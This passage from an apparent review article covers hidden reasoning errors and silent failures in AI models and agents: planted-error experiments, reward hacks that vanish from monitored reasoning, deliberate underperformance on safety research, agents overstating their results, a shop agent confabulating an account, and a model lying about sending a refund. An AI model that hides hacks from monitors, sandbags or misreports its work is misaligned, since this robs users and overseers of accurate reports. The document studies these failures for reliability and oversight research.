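Some researchers doubt that the written steps matter much. Quanta Magazine describes an experiment from Subbarao Kambhampati's laboratory at Arizona State University in which replacing a model's correct reasoning texts with incorrect or irrelevant ones did not worsen its performance on a formal reasoning task. Kambhampati compares the steps to mumbling to jog one's memory, where the exact words hardly matter. In another study, 30–60% of the steps had minimal effect on open-weight models' answers to mathematics questions. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI dismisses related negative results from Apple as the product of a training quirk that models since GPT-5.5 no longer have.

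Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, offer a way to reconcile some of these findings. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, had answered correctly in several written steps. They changed one step, for instance by turning a 2 into a 7 or confidently asserting a wrong answer. They then deleted everything after that step and had the model continue. If the answer depends on the written steps, the error should carry through to the final answer.

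The planted error led to a wrong answer more often on tasks that were harder for the model. On GSM8K, where the model normally got 86.5% of answers right, the error led to a wrong answer in only 3.9% of cases. This rose to 22.3% on MMLU, a general knowledge test where the model's normal accuracy was 74.8%, and to 40.9% on a set of hard reasoning tasks where it was 57.9%. The errors planted in GSM8K were of a different type, but further tests suggest that this matters little. Changing a number in a hard multi-step arithmetic problem led to a wrong answer 64.5% of the time.

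On GSM8K, Jia and Mu found that the model carried on as if the error were not there in 94.5% of cases and explicitly corrected it in only 1.6%. The boundary between these two outcomes is uncertain because it shifted a great deal when they reworded the instructions for the classifying model, although the share of wrong answers did not change.

This makes it harder to monitor a model by reading its reasoning, on both easy and hard tasks. On an easy task, the text can contain a mistake that doesn't affect the answer, so it reveals little about how the model reached that answer. On a hard task, the steps matter more, but an error in one often carries through to the answer. Carried-over errors also affect agents, which continue from text supplied by tools or other agents and sometimes misreport their own results. A small model trained specifically to reason carried over fewer of the planted errors,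 so training can reduce the problem. However, Jia and Mu tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and tasks that are hard for these models may be easy for a current leading one.

### Training that makes shortcuts harder to see

Penalising bad reasoning in a model's text may hide it rather than remove it. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run where the reward depended partly on the model's written reasoning. During training, words associated with reward hacking (scoring well without doing the task as intended) became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but the features of solutions that indicate hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that went unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

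If the 26% increase reflects the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end. The number left unmentioned would have roughly quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46, while the reasoning came to look cleaner. In a comparable run where the scoring had no access to the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks at a roughly constant rate, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. The penalized run was not part of any production model, so its figures don't describe Gemini 4 Argon. Even at the end, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of the hacks in its reasoning, so reading it would have caught most of them.

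Models rewarded only for the result can also leave shortcuts out of their reasoning. Young reports that when Chen and colleagues' training led models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. Google's comparison suggests that developers can avoid making such omissions worse by keeping penalties away from the reasoning, but it doesn't show how to make a model mention the shortcuts it already leaves out.

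Deliberate underperformance is a separate problem. OpenAI documented it in November 2026, reporting that GPT-6 Astra had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing the drop in quality. Someone who sees only the output may not be able to tell this from an honest mistake.

### Detecting errors by asking again

If reading one answer is not enough, a user can ask for several and see whether they agree. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (2024), Farquhar and colleagues measure how much the answers differ in meaning. Their measure, entropy, is zero when all the answers agree and grows as they spread out. They compare meanings because answers can be worded differently but say the same thing, as with "3 July", "July 3rd" and "He was born on the third of July".

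Suppose a model answers a question about someone's birthday ten times, with the temperature high enough for the answers to vary. A second model compares the answers in pairs and puts two in the same group if each implies the other. Say this gives one group of four answers meaning 3 July, one of three meaning 15 June and one of three meaning 1 January. If p is the share of answers in each group, the semantic entropy is the sum of −p ln p over the groups:

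−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 1.09

If all ten answers had meant 3 July, the entropy would be 0, even if the model had worded them differently. If they had given ten different dates, the entropy would be ln 10, or about 2.30. A developer can choose an entropy threshold above which the system warns the user or abstains. The method needs no reference answer or training on the topic, but generating ten answers takes about ten times as much computation as generating one.

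The method misses errors that a model repeats every time. If all ten answers to the question about Moses and the Ark are "two", the entropy is 0, the same as for ten identical correct answers.

Asking the reverse of a question can expose some of these repeated errors. If a model answers "no" ten times out of ten to both a question and its reverse, semantic entropy is 0 for each, yet the answers contradict each other. Arcuschin and colleagues' question pairs can detect such contradictions. But the method works only for questions that have a logical opposite, and it can't show which answer is wrong.

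Researchers can also look for signs of error in the model's internal activity, which requires only one answer. Klassert (2026), in *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, recorded this activity while four open-weight models wrote programs, then trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict whether each program would pass its tests. In the best settings, the probe rated a working program above a faulty one about 90% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In programs known to be faulty, the three lines a probe rated most suspicious included the point of failure in up to 81% of cases.

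Probes can also learn something other than what they were meant to predict. Jia and Mu trained one to predict how a model would respond to a planted error, and it seemed to be right 99.9% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 75.0% after they corrected flaws in how they had labelled the responses, because the old labels had partly reflected the type of planted error. Klassert's labels are more reliable because they record whether a program passes its tests. But Klassert's probes were less accurate in other settings, especially on tasks resembling real software projects. The study also didn't include resampling, so it is still unknown how many of a model's consistently repeated errors a probe would catch.

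## Agent tests in which good planning and false beliefs coexist

Most experiments on hidden reasoning errors use single questions. An agent may take hundreds of steps towards one goal, so it has to plan, keep track of what it has done and recover when a command fails. The leading agents now do this very well. They still act on false beliefs, often in the middle of work that is otherwise competent. (A belief here is just a statement that the agent's later steps rely on.)

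### How long a task agents can finish

The best-known measure of this ability comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the length of task at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. Task length is measured by how long a human expert needs, and the agent is usually several times faster. The 80% horizon is defined the same way for an 80% success rate.

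METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. The agent then makes six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve that relates success to length. In a note on its modelling, METR (2026) gives the horizon for any success rate p as

horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. At p = 0.8 the bracket equals 1/4, so the 80% horizon is always shorter than h, and much shorter if β is small.

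In December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Someone who could tolerate one failure in five could therefore give it tasks of about half an hour. Extending METR's fitted curve to 99% success gives a horizon of about seven seconds. This is only an extrapolation, but it shows how slowly the curve approaches certainty. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more very short tasks and a few broken ones would distort the result. METR also corrected a curve-fitting mistake in March 2026, so its current estimates for this model may differ.

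The horizons have grown quickly since then. Gary Marcus puts the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added in May 2026, at up to sixteen hours (*Misplaced panic over AI progress*). Ramez Naam puts the same model's 80% horizon at about four hours (*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*). In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated METR's measurements with longer and more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months (*AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*).

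The exact figures are uncertain. METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and it had few. Its January suite had 228 tasks (METR, 2026). Of these, 31 took eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. Most human times in the November suite are estimates too.

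Marcus objects that 50% is a low bar and that a graph built on it does not measure reliability at all. This is a fair criticism of how people read the graph, though METR also publishes an 80% version, which has risen at a similar rate. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, stresses that the tasks are unrealistic. Software scores them all automatically, and very few penalize a mistake made along the way. An agent that deletes a file because it wrongly believes the file is unimportant may lose nothing in such a test, but the same mistake in a company's database could do serious damage.

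### Proofs that passed a formal verifier

Mathematics gives the clearest evidence that models can carry out very long chains of reasoning. In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central conjecture about how well computers can approximate solutions to hard optimisation problems. "The Mathocalypse", by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes the proof and its formal version for Lean. In December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude that settles the decades-old invariant subspace problem with a counterexample. The blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports that a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

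Lean accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps, so a silent reasoning failure like the one in Claude 3.7 Sonnet's Putnam solution can't remain in the finished formal proof. People still have to check whether the formal statement means the same as the original problem.

These proofs show that a model can find a sound argument that experts had missed for decades. They show little about how often the model was wrong before it succeeded, because nobody has to rely on the failed attempts. The same model could later give a mathematician a false date for a theorem, and Lean could not catch that error.

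### Research work without an automatic check

METR's November update included tasks that need judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers found none of the designs useful, and that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal adds that the best result, from Claude Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar", while a year earlier every model had been clearly below it. METR used only a few tasks of this kind, so the pace of improvement is hard to estimate.

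Real work inside AI companies shows a similar gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of the company's research tasks that agents completed on their own rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the software that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that assignments that look finished can contain mistakes that take substantial human work to correct.

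Naam calculates from the companies' data that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Extrapolations from METR's chart give task lengths 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the difference arises because METR times people who are new to a task, and a specialist who knows the project might be up to ten times faster. Even with the full factor of ten, a gap of three or four times remains, probably because real work is messier, with incomplete instructions and no scoring program.

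An agent can finish a research project with a false belief about its own results. In "Can AI automate AI R&D yet?" (October 2026), Epoch AI asked agents to invent a method for training models and compared the results with a recent human method that the agents had not seen. After thousands of dollars of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol had achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 had achieved 2%. Both agents' write-ups overstated what they had found, so a manager who read only the write-ups would have thought the projects had gone much better than they had.

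METR's own test used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, six models tried to improve on an already fast version, with up to $10,000 per run for computing and operating costs. METR checked the apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 and found that they were random noise.

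Noise can mislead even an agent with a sensible plan. Suppose it tries 50 changes to speed up training, none of which has any effect, and training time varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1%. The best of the 50 will look about 2.2% faster on average. If the agent keeps that change and builds on it, its later steps may all be reasonable, but they rest on an improvement that does not exist. Repeating the fastest run several times would expose the mistake. Human researchers run replications because they make this error too.

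### The same agent on the same task

A single run can't show whether an agent succeeds dependably. Rabanser and colleagues, whose repeated runs at temperature zero revealed how much agents vary, define reliability through four properties that recur in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. They measure these with twelve metrics:

| Property | What the metrics measure | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
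| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, kinds of action, order of actions and cost | Outcomes varied in all models, and the order of actions varied more than the kinds |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives technical faults, changed data formats and reworded instructions | Most models coped with faults and formats, but rewording still hurt many |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination between successes and failures, and a score that combines the two | Calibration improved, while discrimination improved on one benchmark and mostly worsened on the other |
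| Safety | How often an agent breaks a rule, and how much harm that does | The newest models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds were the commonest violation |

The models date from early 2024 to late 2025 and range from GPT-4 Turbo to Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus. They worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. Rabanser and colleagues used 26 of its 50 airline tasks, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24.

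Over 18 months of releases, accuracy rose steadily on both benchmarks. Overall reliability, which averages consistency, predictability and robustness, improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Each metric is meant to separate reliability from ability. The robustness metrics, for example, divide an agent's accuracy under difficult conditions by its ordinary accuracy, so an agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.75, the same as one that falls from 40% to 30%.

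The formula for consistent outcomes divides the variance of an agent's five results by the variance expected at its success rate. Since each result is either a success or a failure, the score depends only on whether all five agree. An agent that succeeds four times out of five gets the same low mark for that task as one that succeeds three times, while an agent that always fails gets full marks. This helps explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. It also means that consistency is useful only together with accuracy, as the coding agents that submitted nearly identical faulty repairs showed.

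Discrimination, which is how well an agent's confidence separates its successes from its failures, matters most for silent failures. An agent that reports 70% confidence on every task and succeeds on 70% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which results to check. On GAIA, newer models were generally better calibrated than older ones but worse at discrimination.

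Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall average because averages hide rare disasters. To score safety, they multiply the share of tasks with a violation by the average severity and subtract the product from 1. An agent that does severe damage in 2% of tasks would still score 0.98 out of 1. Their safety results also depend on a language model's judgments. They ran each benchmark with only one scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and other scaffolds might give different reliability profiles.

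ShellBench, a newer test, suggests that the problem persists in current models. It gives agents personal tasks in a simulated environment with emails, calendars, receipts, outdated information and phishing attempts, and runs each task three times under identical conditions. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports that GPT-6 Astra did best but succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks. Which agent did best also depended on the software around it, as Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in one environment and lost to it in another.

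About 10% of the attempts that generally produced the right result broke at least one safety requirement. In one task, agents failed to allow time for picking up a child from school in 79.5% of cases. In another, they recommended duplicate or incorrect bill payments in 40.3% of cases. A schedule that leaves no time for the school pickup can still be consistent with every appointment the agent took into account. The calendar would look fine to the user, who might notice the omission only after missing the pickup.

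### An agent that ran a shop

Anthropic and the AI safety company Andon Labs observed this combination over a longer period in Project Vend, in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month in spring 2025. The agent chose products, set prices, ordered stock and dealt with customers by message, while people from Andon Labs did the physical work. It found suppliers for unusual requests, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and started taking pre-orders after a customer suggested it.

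For a time, the agent also told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. Later it referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, where nobody of that name worked. When an employee pointed this out, the agent threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed the original contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the Simpsons. Looking for a new supplier is reasonable when a partner denies a real agreement, but the agent had confabulated this one, so its response made matters worse.

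The shop's agent also made ordinary planning mistakes. It sold metal cubes below cost, gave discounts to almost anyone who asked, and lost money overall. In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer Claude models had better records of stock and costs and had to check prices and delivery times before quoting them. The shop then mostly made a profit. The agent still nearly agreed to buy onions at a fixed price for later delivery, but an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. No procedure checked whether a deal was legal.

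Andon Labs' Vending-Bench simulates a similar business, so the test can be run repeatedly. In the original 2025 version, the agent started with $500 and paid a fee of $2 a day. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of about $2,200, compared with $844 for the one human who tried the task, but some runs went badly wrong. A typical failure began when the agent assumed that an order had arrived because its delivery date had come. It tried to stock goods that were not there, then drew further conclusions from the failure. In one run, it decided that the business had closed, mistook the daily fee for a crime and tried to report it to the FBI.

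The collapses did not clearly coincide with the agent's memory filling up, so a full memory does not explain them well. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 on a harder successor to the test that covers a simulated year. It also decided not to send a customer a refund, then told the customer it had sent one. Unlike the agent that was mistaken about the missing delivery, it misreported facts it had right.

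### Systematic and incoherent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models that fail on long tasks tend to fail in the same way each time. They split a model's error into bias, which repeated attempts share, and variance, which differs between attempts. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that answers 13 three times has a mean squared error of 9, all of it bias. A model that answers 7, 10 and 13 has a mean squared error of 6, all of it variance, because its average is right. They define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance.

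Across multiple-choice questions, coding tasks and other tests, errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Larger models were more coherent on easy tasks, but their incoherence stayed the same or grew on hard ones. Averaging several attempts reduced incoherence, but an agent can't average actions that it can't undo, such as payments.

Incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model improves. If a larger model halves its bias but reduces its variance only a little, it makes fewer errors, and a larger share of them are erratic. The result suggests that on long, hard tasks one successful trial is weak evidence about the next, though it does not mean that the best models are chaotic overall.

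In METR's data on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt were a coin toss, an agent would succeed on six out of six attempts for only about one task in 64, rather than a third. Retrying helps with the mixed third, but not with the tasks that the agent always fails.

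### Why competence and false beliefs coexist

A plan can be sound even if its premise is false. An agent that wrongly believes a delivery has arrived may still plan efficiently how to put the goods on the shelves. Better planning can increase the damage, because the agent gets further before anyone stops it. The agent's written reasoning may not reveal the false premise, since it can leave out what determined an action.

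Training is part of the cause. Newsroom America notes that reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check the result, but is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. A model gets no reward for a program that fails its tests, but an unsupported remark in the accompanying message usually doesn't affect the reward unless the developer has built a check for that too. A model trained this way should improve fastest at whatever the checks cover, which fits the difference between its proofs and its designs for METR's evaluations.

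Agents also get feedback on only some of their errors during a task. If an agent types the wrong file name, the computer returns an error message, and the agent can correct itself at the next step. But if it gives a customer a payment account that does not exist, no error message appears. The error surfaces only when a payment fails, perhaps days later and outside the agent's view. An agent may therefore recover from dozens of failed commands, which looks impressive in a log, and never revisit its false belief that the account exists.

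Simple arithmetic shows how much checking can achieve. Suppose each step has a 99% chance of being right, steps fail independently, and one wrong step ruins the task. Over 100 steps, the chance of success is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

If a checker catches nine errors in ten and the agent then repairs them, the failure rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%:

0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

The chance is back at 37% over 1,000 steps, so this checker lets the agent handle tasks ten times as long. Such gains may explain part of the growth in time horizons. Marcus attributes much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters and verification rather than to larger models.

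Now suppose the task also depends on a premise that is false one time in five and that no step tests. The chance of success with the checker is then 0.8 × 0.90, or 72%, and even a perfect checker would raise it only to 80%. About 71 tasks in 100 fail without the checker and 28 fail with it, and in both cases 20 of the failures have a false premise. As agents get better at individual steps, untested false premises cause a growing share of the remaining failures.

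If every minute of work carried the same risk of a fatal error, an agent's 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon, but for Claude Opus 4.5 it was about a tenth. Some short tasks must therefore have been very hard for it and some long ones easy, and GPT-5's results suggest the same pattern. Many wrong steps are also harmless or easy to undo. Anyone estimating an agent's reliability therefore has to measure it on the intended work rather than calculate it from a success rate per step.

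### The case that these failures are temporary or overstated

Better models make fewer of these mistakes. In the NanoGPT test, the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 achieved real improvements of about 1% and 1.5%. Success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour research tasks doubled in seven months. An agent that looks in the storeroom before it stocks the shelves is testing its premise, and developers can train agents to do this more often.

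Reliability needs separate attention because two agents with 90% accuracy can differ a great deal in how they fail. If an agent always fails on the same kind of task, its owner can give those tasks to a person, but if it fails on a different tenth each day, the owner has to check everything. Some people think a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. Rabanser and colleagues accept this in the limit, since a model that always succeeds is also consistent.

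Faulty tests also make models look worse than they are. Rabanser and colleagues found much better accuracy and calibration on the 26 verified τ-bench tasks than on the full set. An agent that confidently gives the right answer seems overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 paper from Apple. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models on puzzles of increasing difficulty and found that accuracy fell to zero beyond a certain puzzle size. One puzzle was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The models had to write out every move, and a stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.

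In a reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Alex Lawsen argued that the test itself caused much of the collapse. With 15 disks, the solution has 32,767 moves, more than the models had room to write. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program that prints the moves, models could write one. Another puzzle, about ferrying people across a river, has no solution at some of the sizes Apple used, and Apple marked models wrong for not solving it at those sizes.

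The objection about the river puzzle is decisive, but the one about length applies only to the larger towers. Models also failed with ten disks, which need 1,023 moves, or perhaps 10,000 tokens, well within the 64,000-token limit. Small slips could explain that, since a model with 99.9% accuracy per move would complete all 1,023 moves only 36% of the time. Apple's researchers also found that giving the models the correct procedure hardly helped. In that experiment the plan was right and the premises were true, but the models still made mistakes in carrying it out.

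## Observation of systems in use

People who use a system every day, unlike those who test it, usually have no known correct answers to check it against, so a silent failure can last until somebody happens to notice it. Wu, an independent researcher, kept a detailed record of such failures in a personal assistant that has run continuously since March 2026.

The assistant runs on one Mac and exchanges messages with its owner through WhatsApp and Discord. About 40 scheduled jobs gather material, update a collection of notes and send digests. Eight providers supply the language models. The system has 4,286 unit tests, each of which checks a small piece of code, and 827 checks of its configuration and operation.

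Between 9 April and 2 June, Wu documented 22 incidents in which something had failed while every automatic indicator stayed green. They lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. Wu left out crashes that announced themselves and sorted the rest by how the error escaped notice:

| How the error escaped notice | Incidents | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The production computer behaved differently from the development one | 1 | A text tool stopped at an invalid character and disabled a monitoring script for seven days |
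| The code relied on a wrong assumption | 4 | A function looked for a file in three wrong places, then ran without its filter for five days |
| A component swallowed the error or stripped out its cause | 5 | An alert read only "HTTP 502: Bad Gateway", when the real cause was a used-up quota |
| A model or fallback program produced plausible false output | 4 | A digest announced a software release that had not happened |
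| Someone skipped a step, or a diagnostic tool was itself blocked | 8 | A finished daily job never ran because nobody had added it to the schedule |

In the 60-day incident, backups to an external drive kept failing because macOS denied scheduled jobs access to it. macOS also blocked the tools meant to diagnose the problem, so they returned empty output, which the system recorded as normal. Wu ruled out six other explanations before finding the denials in the operating system's log.

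Wu considers only the fourth class specific to language models, and one of its four incidents involved no false text from a model. In that incident, a model call failed, a simple filter sent out leftover headings as a weekly review, and a status file recorded that a model had written it. Most of the 22 incidents therefore began in the software around the models, though models contributed to some of the others. In the 13-hour incident, an agent wrote "task complete" in a file whose name the system reserved for control instructions. Any text in that file made the model answer every message with a short code. Another component deleted the code before sending the reply, so the user received nothing even though every component worked as designed.

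### How an error message became an industry analysis

The incident mentioned earlier, in which a model turned an error page into an industry analysis, began with one malformed character. A nightly job divides about 290 notes among several model calls that look for interesting signals, and a final call combines the results. One night, text copied from the web contained half of a two-part character code, which is invalid by itself. The program preparing a request stopped at this character, so the request was incomplete, and the receiving software rejected it with the message "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON".

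Programs have two standard output streams, one for results and one for diagnostic messages. The job's logging function wrote the error message to the results stream. The script that started the job treated everything in that stream as the model's findings and stored it in a cache. The final model call therefore received a list of error messages, with instructions to find connections between different fields. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", and the system sent it to the user as a routine digest. According to Wu, trouble at a technology platform is the most likely story to fit a text full of error codes.

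Wu calls this behaviour "fail-plausible", meaning that the system turns an internal error into output that is false but coherent and suited to the context. Like a gray failure, a fail-plausible one escapes the monitoring software, but it also gives the user output that looks like evidence of normal operation.

According to Wu, nearly every incident had three parts: a trigger that starts the failure, an amplifier that spreads it through the system, and a concealer that hides it until a person notices. Here the malformed character was the trigger, the misdirected logging was the amplifier, and the model's fluent prose helped conceal the failure. Wu advises against repairing only the trigger, because there will always be another malformed character, while a system has a limited number of amplifiers and concealers. Every recurrence in the record followed a repair that fixed only the trigger.

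Wu added several defences. The decisive one was `>&2`, a three-character instruction that sends the log messages to the diagnostic stream. This broke the chain of errors, so part of the cause was an ordinary bug that an engineer could find and fix. The model also contributed, because without it the same bug would have produced a digest full of "HTTP Error 400", and the user would have seen at once that something was broken.

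Another fabrication began when the system saved an automatic alert in the chat history as an ordinary message. When the user asked an unrelated question 36 minutes later, the model replied that it had received a follow-up task and told the user to change a security setting on the Mac. Wu now labels alerts and removes them before the conversation reaches a model. The system also marks how trustworthy each source is, because the false release announcement had come from accurate but unlabeled background material.

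### How people found the failures

A person reading the assistant's output found roughly 70% of the failures, for example by noticing that a digest seemed shallow or that the previous day's analysis had not arrived. Unit tests found almost none, but Wu included only failures that had gone silent, which excluded any that a test caught early. The 70% may also reflect an unusually attentive owner, since Wu set aside half an hour a week to read the output and kept finding problems that the automatic checks had missed.

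Wu also had a language model review the previous day's output. The model found real problems, including a fabrication and two bugs in the reviewing job itself, but it wrongly reported that a text had been cut off.

Wu then assessed whether the checks in place at the time could have prevented the first 15 incidents. The checks would have fully prevented none and given partial warning of two. In 12 cases, nobody had thought to check for that kind of problem. The checks Wu added afterwards would at least partly block 13 of the 15 from happening again. Wu concludes that such checks are good at preventing repeats but poor at predicting new failures. The claim about new failures needs caution, because the record includes only failures that the checks did not prevent, so one would expect the number of preventable incidents in it to be near zero.

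A check can fail silently too. In Wu's system, 67 checks had been running an empty string instead of their code, so they passed for months regardless of the system's state. Wu discovered this after deliberately breaking something to test a new check, which still passed. Wu now tests every new check this way.

The study covers one system, and its two operators classified the incidents without outside reviewers. One operator was an AI, Anthropic's Claude, which helped to build the defences, co-wrote the incident reports and drafted the paper under Wu's supervision. The incident reports and code are public, so others can check the counts, but they can't use them to estimate how common such failures are in other systems. The record also omits any failure still unnoticed when the study ended, so some may have lasted longer than 60 days.

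### Transcripts of things nobody said

An audit compares a sample of outputs with the original material and can find errors that users have missed. Speech transcription suits this method because an auditor can listen to the recording. In 2023, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues ran OpenAI's speech recognition system, Whisper, on 13,140 short recordings from a research archive (*Careless Whisper*, 2024). Some of the speakers had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

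The researchers confirmed that Whisper invented text for 187 recordings, or 1.4%. In one, the speaker said only "pick the bread and peanut butter". Whisper's April transcript went on to describe combining softened butter in a large mixing bowl, and its May transcript included an instruction to dip two or three sticks in egg wash. About 38% of the affected transcripts contained something potentially harmful, such as violence, an invented illness or a false claim of authority. In one of these, Whisper added a "terror knife" and several killings to a remark about a boy taking an umbrella.

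Koenecke and colleagues found these cases by looking for text that changed between two runs. They would have missed any invented text that Whisper repeated word for word, so the true rate was probably higher. Later work suggests that repeated phrases are common when nobody is speaking. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a study in which the later Whisper large-v3 produced text for 40.3% of recordings without speech, often stock phrases like those in subtitles.

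Newer systems still make this mistake. *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of whispered speech, tested three of them on files containing only noise, and they wrote text for 25–29% of the files. A model trained to recognise uncertain signals wrote text for 4.5%. These files contain no speech, so the figures don't apply to ordinary conversation. But conversations contain pauses, and Koenecke and colleagues found more hallucinations in recordings with longer silences. People with aphasia pause more, so the errors affected them disproportionately.

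### Medical notes

AI scribes transcribe a consultation and then draft the note that a clinician will sign. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had 50 doctors compare 450 notes by GPT-4 with transcripts of mock consultations. Two doctors checked every sentence, and a senior clinician settled their disagreements. An error counted as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

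Of 12,999 sentences in the notes, 191 (1.47%) contained a hallucination, and 84 of those (44%) were major. The notes also left out 1,712 of the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts (3.45%), and 286 of these omissions (16.7%) were major. Hallucinations were more likely than omissions to be major, but there were more than three times as many major omissions. On average, there was one major hallucination per five notes and almost two major omissions per three notes.

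These averages cover 18 ways of instructing the model, some much worse than others. One version, which had the model extract a list of facts before writing the note, produced 25 major hallucinations in 25 notes, compared with 4 under a version without that step, even though the step seems like a safeguard. The study's best instructions produced one or two. The researchers were developing their own product, so they had an interest in showing that such improvements were possible.

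*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) covers a two-month pilot at the University of California, Davis, in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes. The physicians rated 356 of the drafts from their own consultations. They reported hallucinations in 11.5% and omissions in 18%. In 5.3%, they found an error that could cause serious harm if left uncorrected, such as a false statement that the patient had diabetes or an instruction to take aspirin that the physician had not given.

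These physicians had seen the patients, but they did not systematically compare the drafts with a transcript, so they may have overlooked errors. They had also volunteered for the pilot. In separate data on 960 notes, physicians left 14.9% unedited. This does not necessarily indicate carelessness, since the physicians found nothing wrong with 68% of the drafts they rated.

A rate per sentence can sound far more reassuring than a rate per note. The notes in Asgari and colleagues' study averaged 29 sentences. If hallucinations fell at random with a probability of 1.47% per sentence, the share of notes with at least one would be

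1 − (1 − 0.0147)²⁹ ≈ 0.35

The real share was probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in bad notes. Such differences in counting help explain why *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting research on medical summaries, cites hallucination rates from 1.47% to 61.6%.

The reviewers' standard matters at least as much as the unit. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 recorded or scripted consultations and obtained 565 notes. A language model flagged 13,678 possible errors, of which 5,898 seemed important enough to examine. Two models then tried to refute each of these, and a third decided when they disagreed. The remaining 618 findings affected 31.3% of the notes. Excluding invented identities and dates, which the scribes might have got right with access to a patient record, the figure was 24.8%.

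Two of the three scribes recorded physical examinations for telephone calls. In one call, the clinician said aloud that an examination would normally follow but was impossible. The note still described the patient's rash under the physical examination heading. A later reader would think the clinician had seen the rash, when the patient had only reported it.

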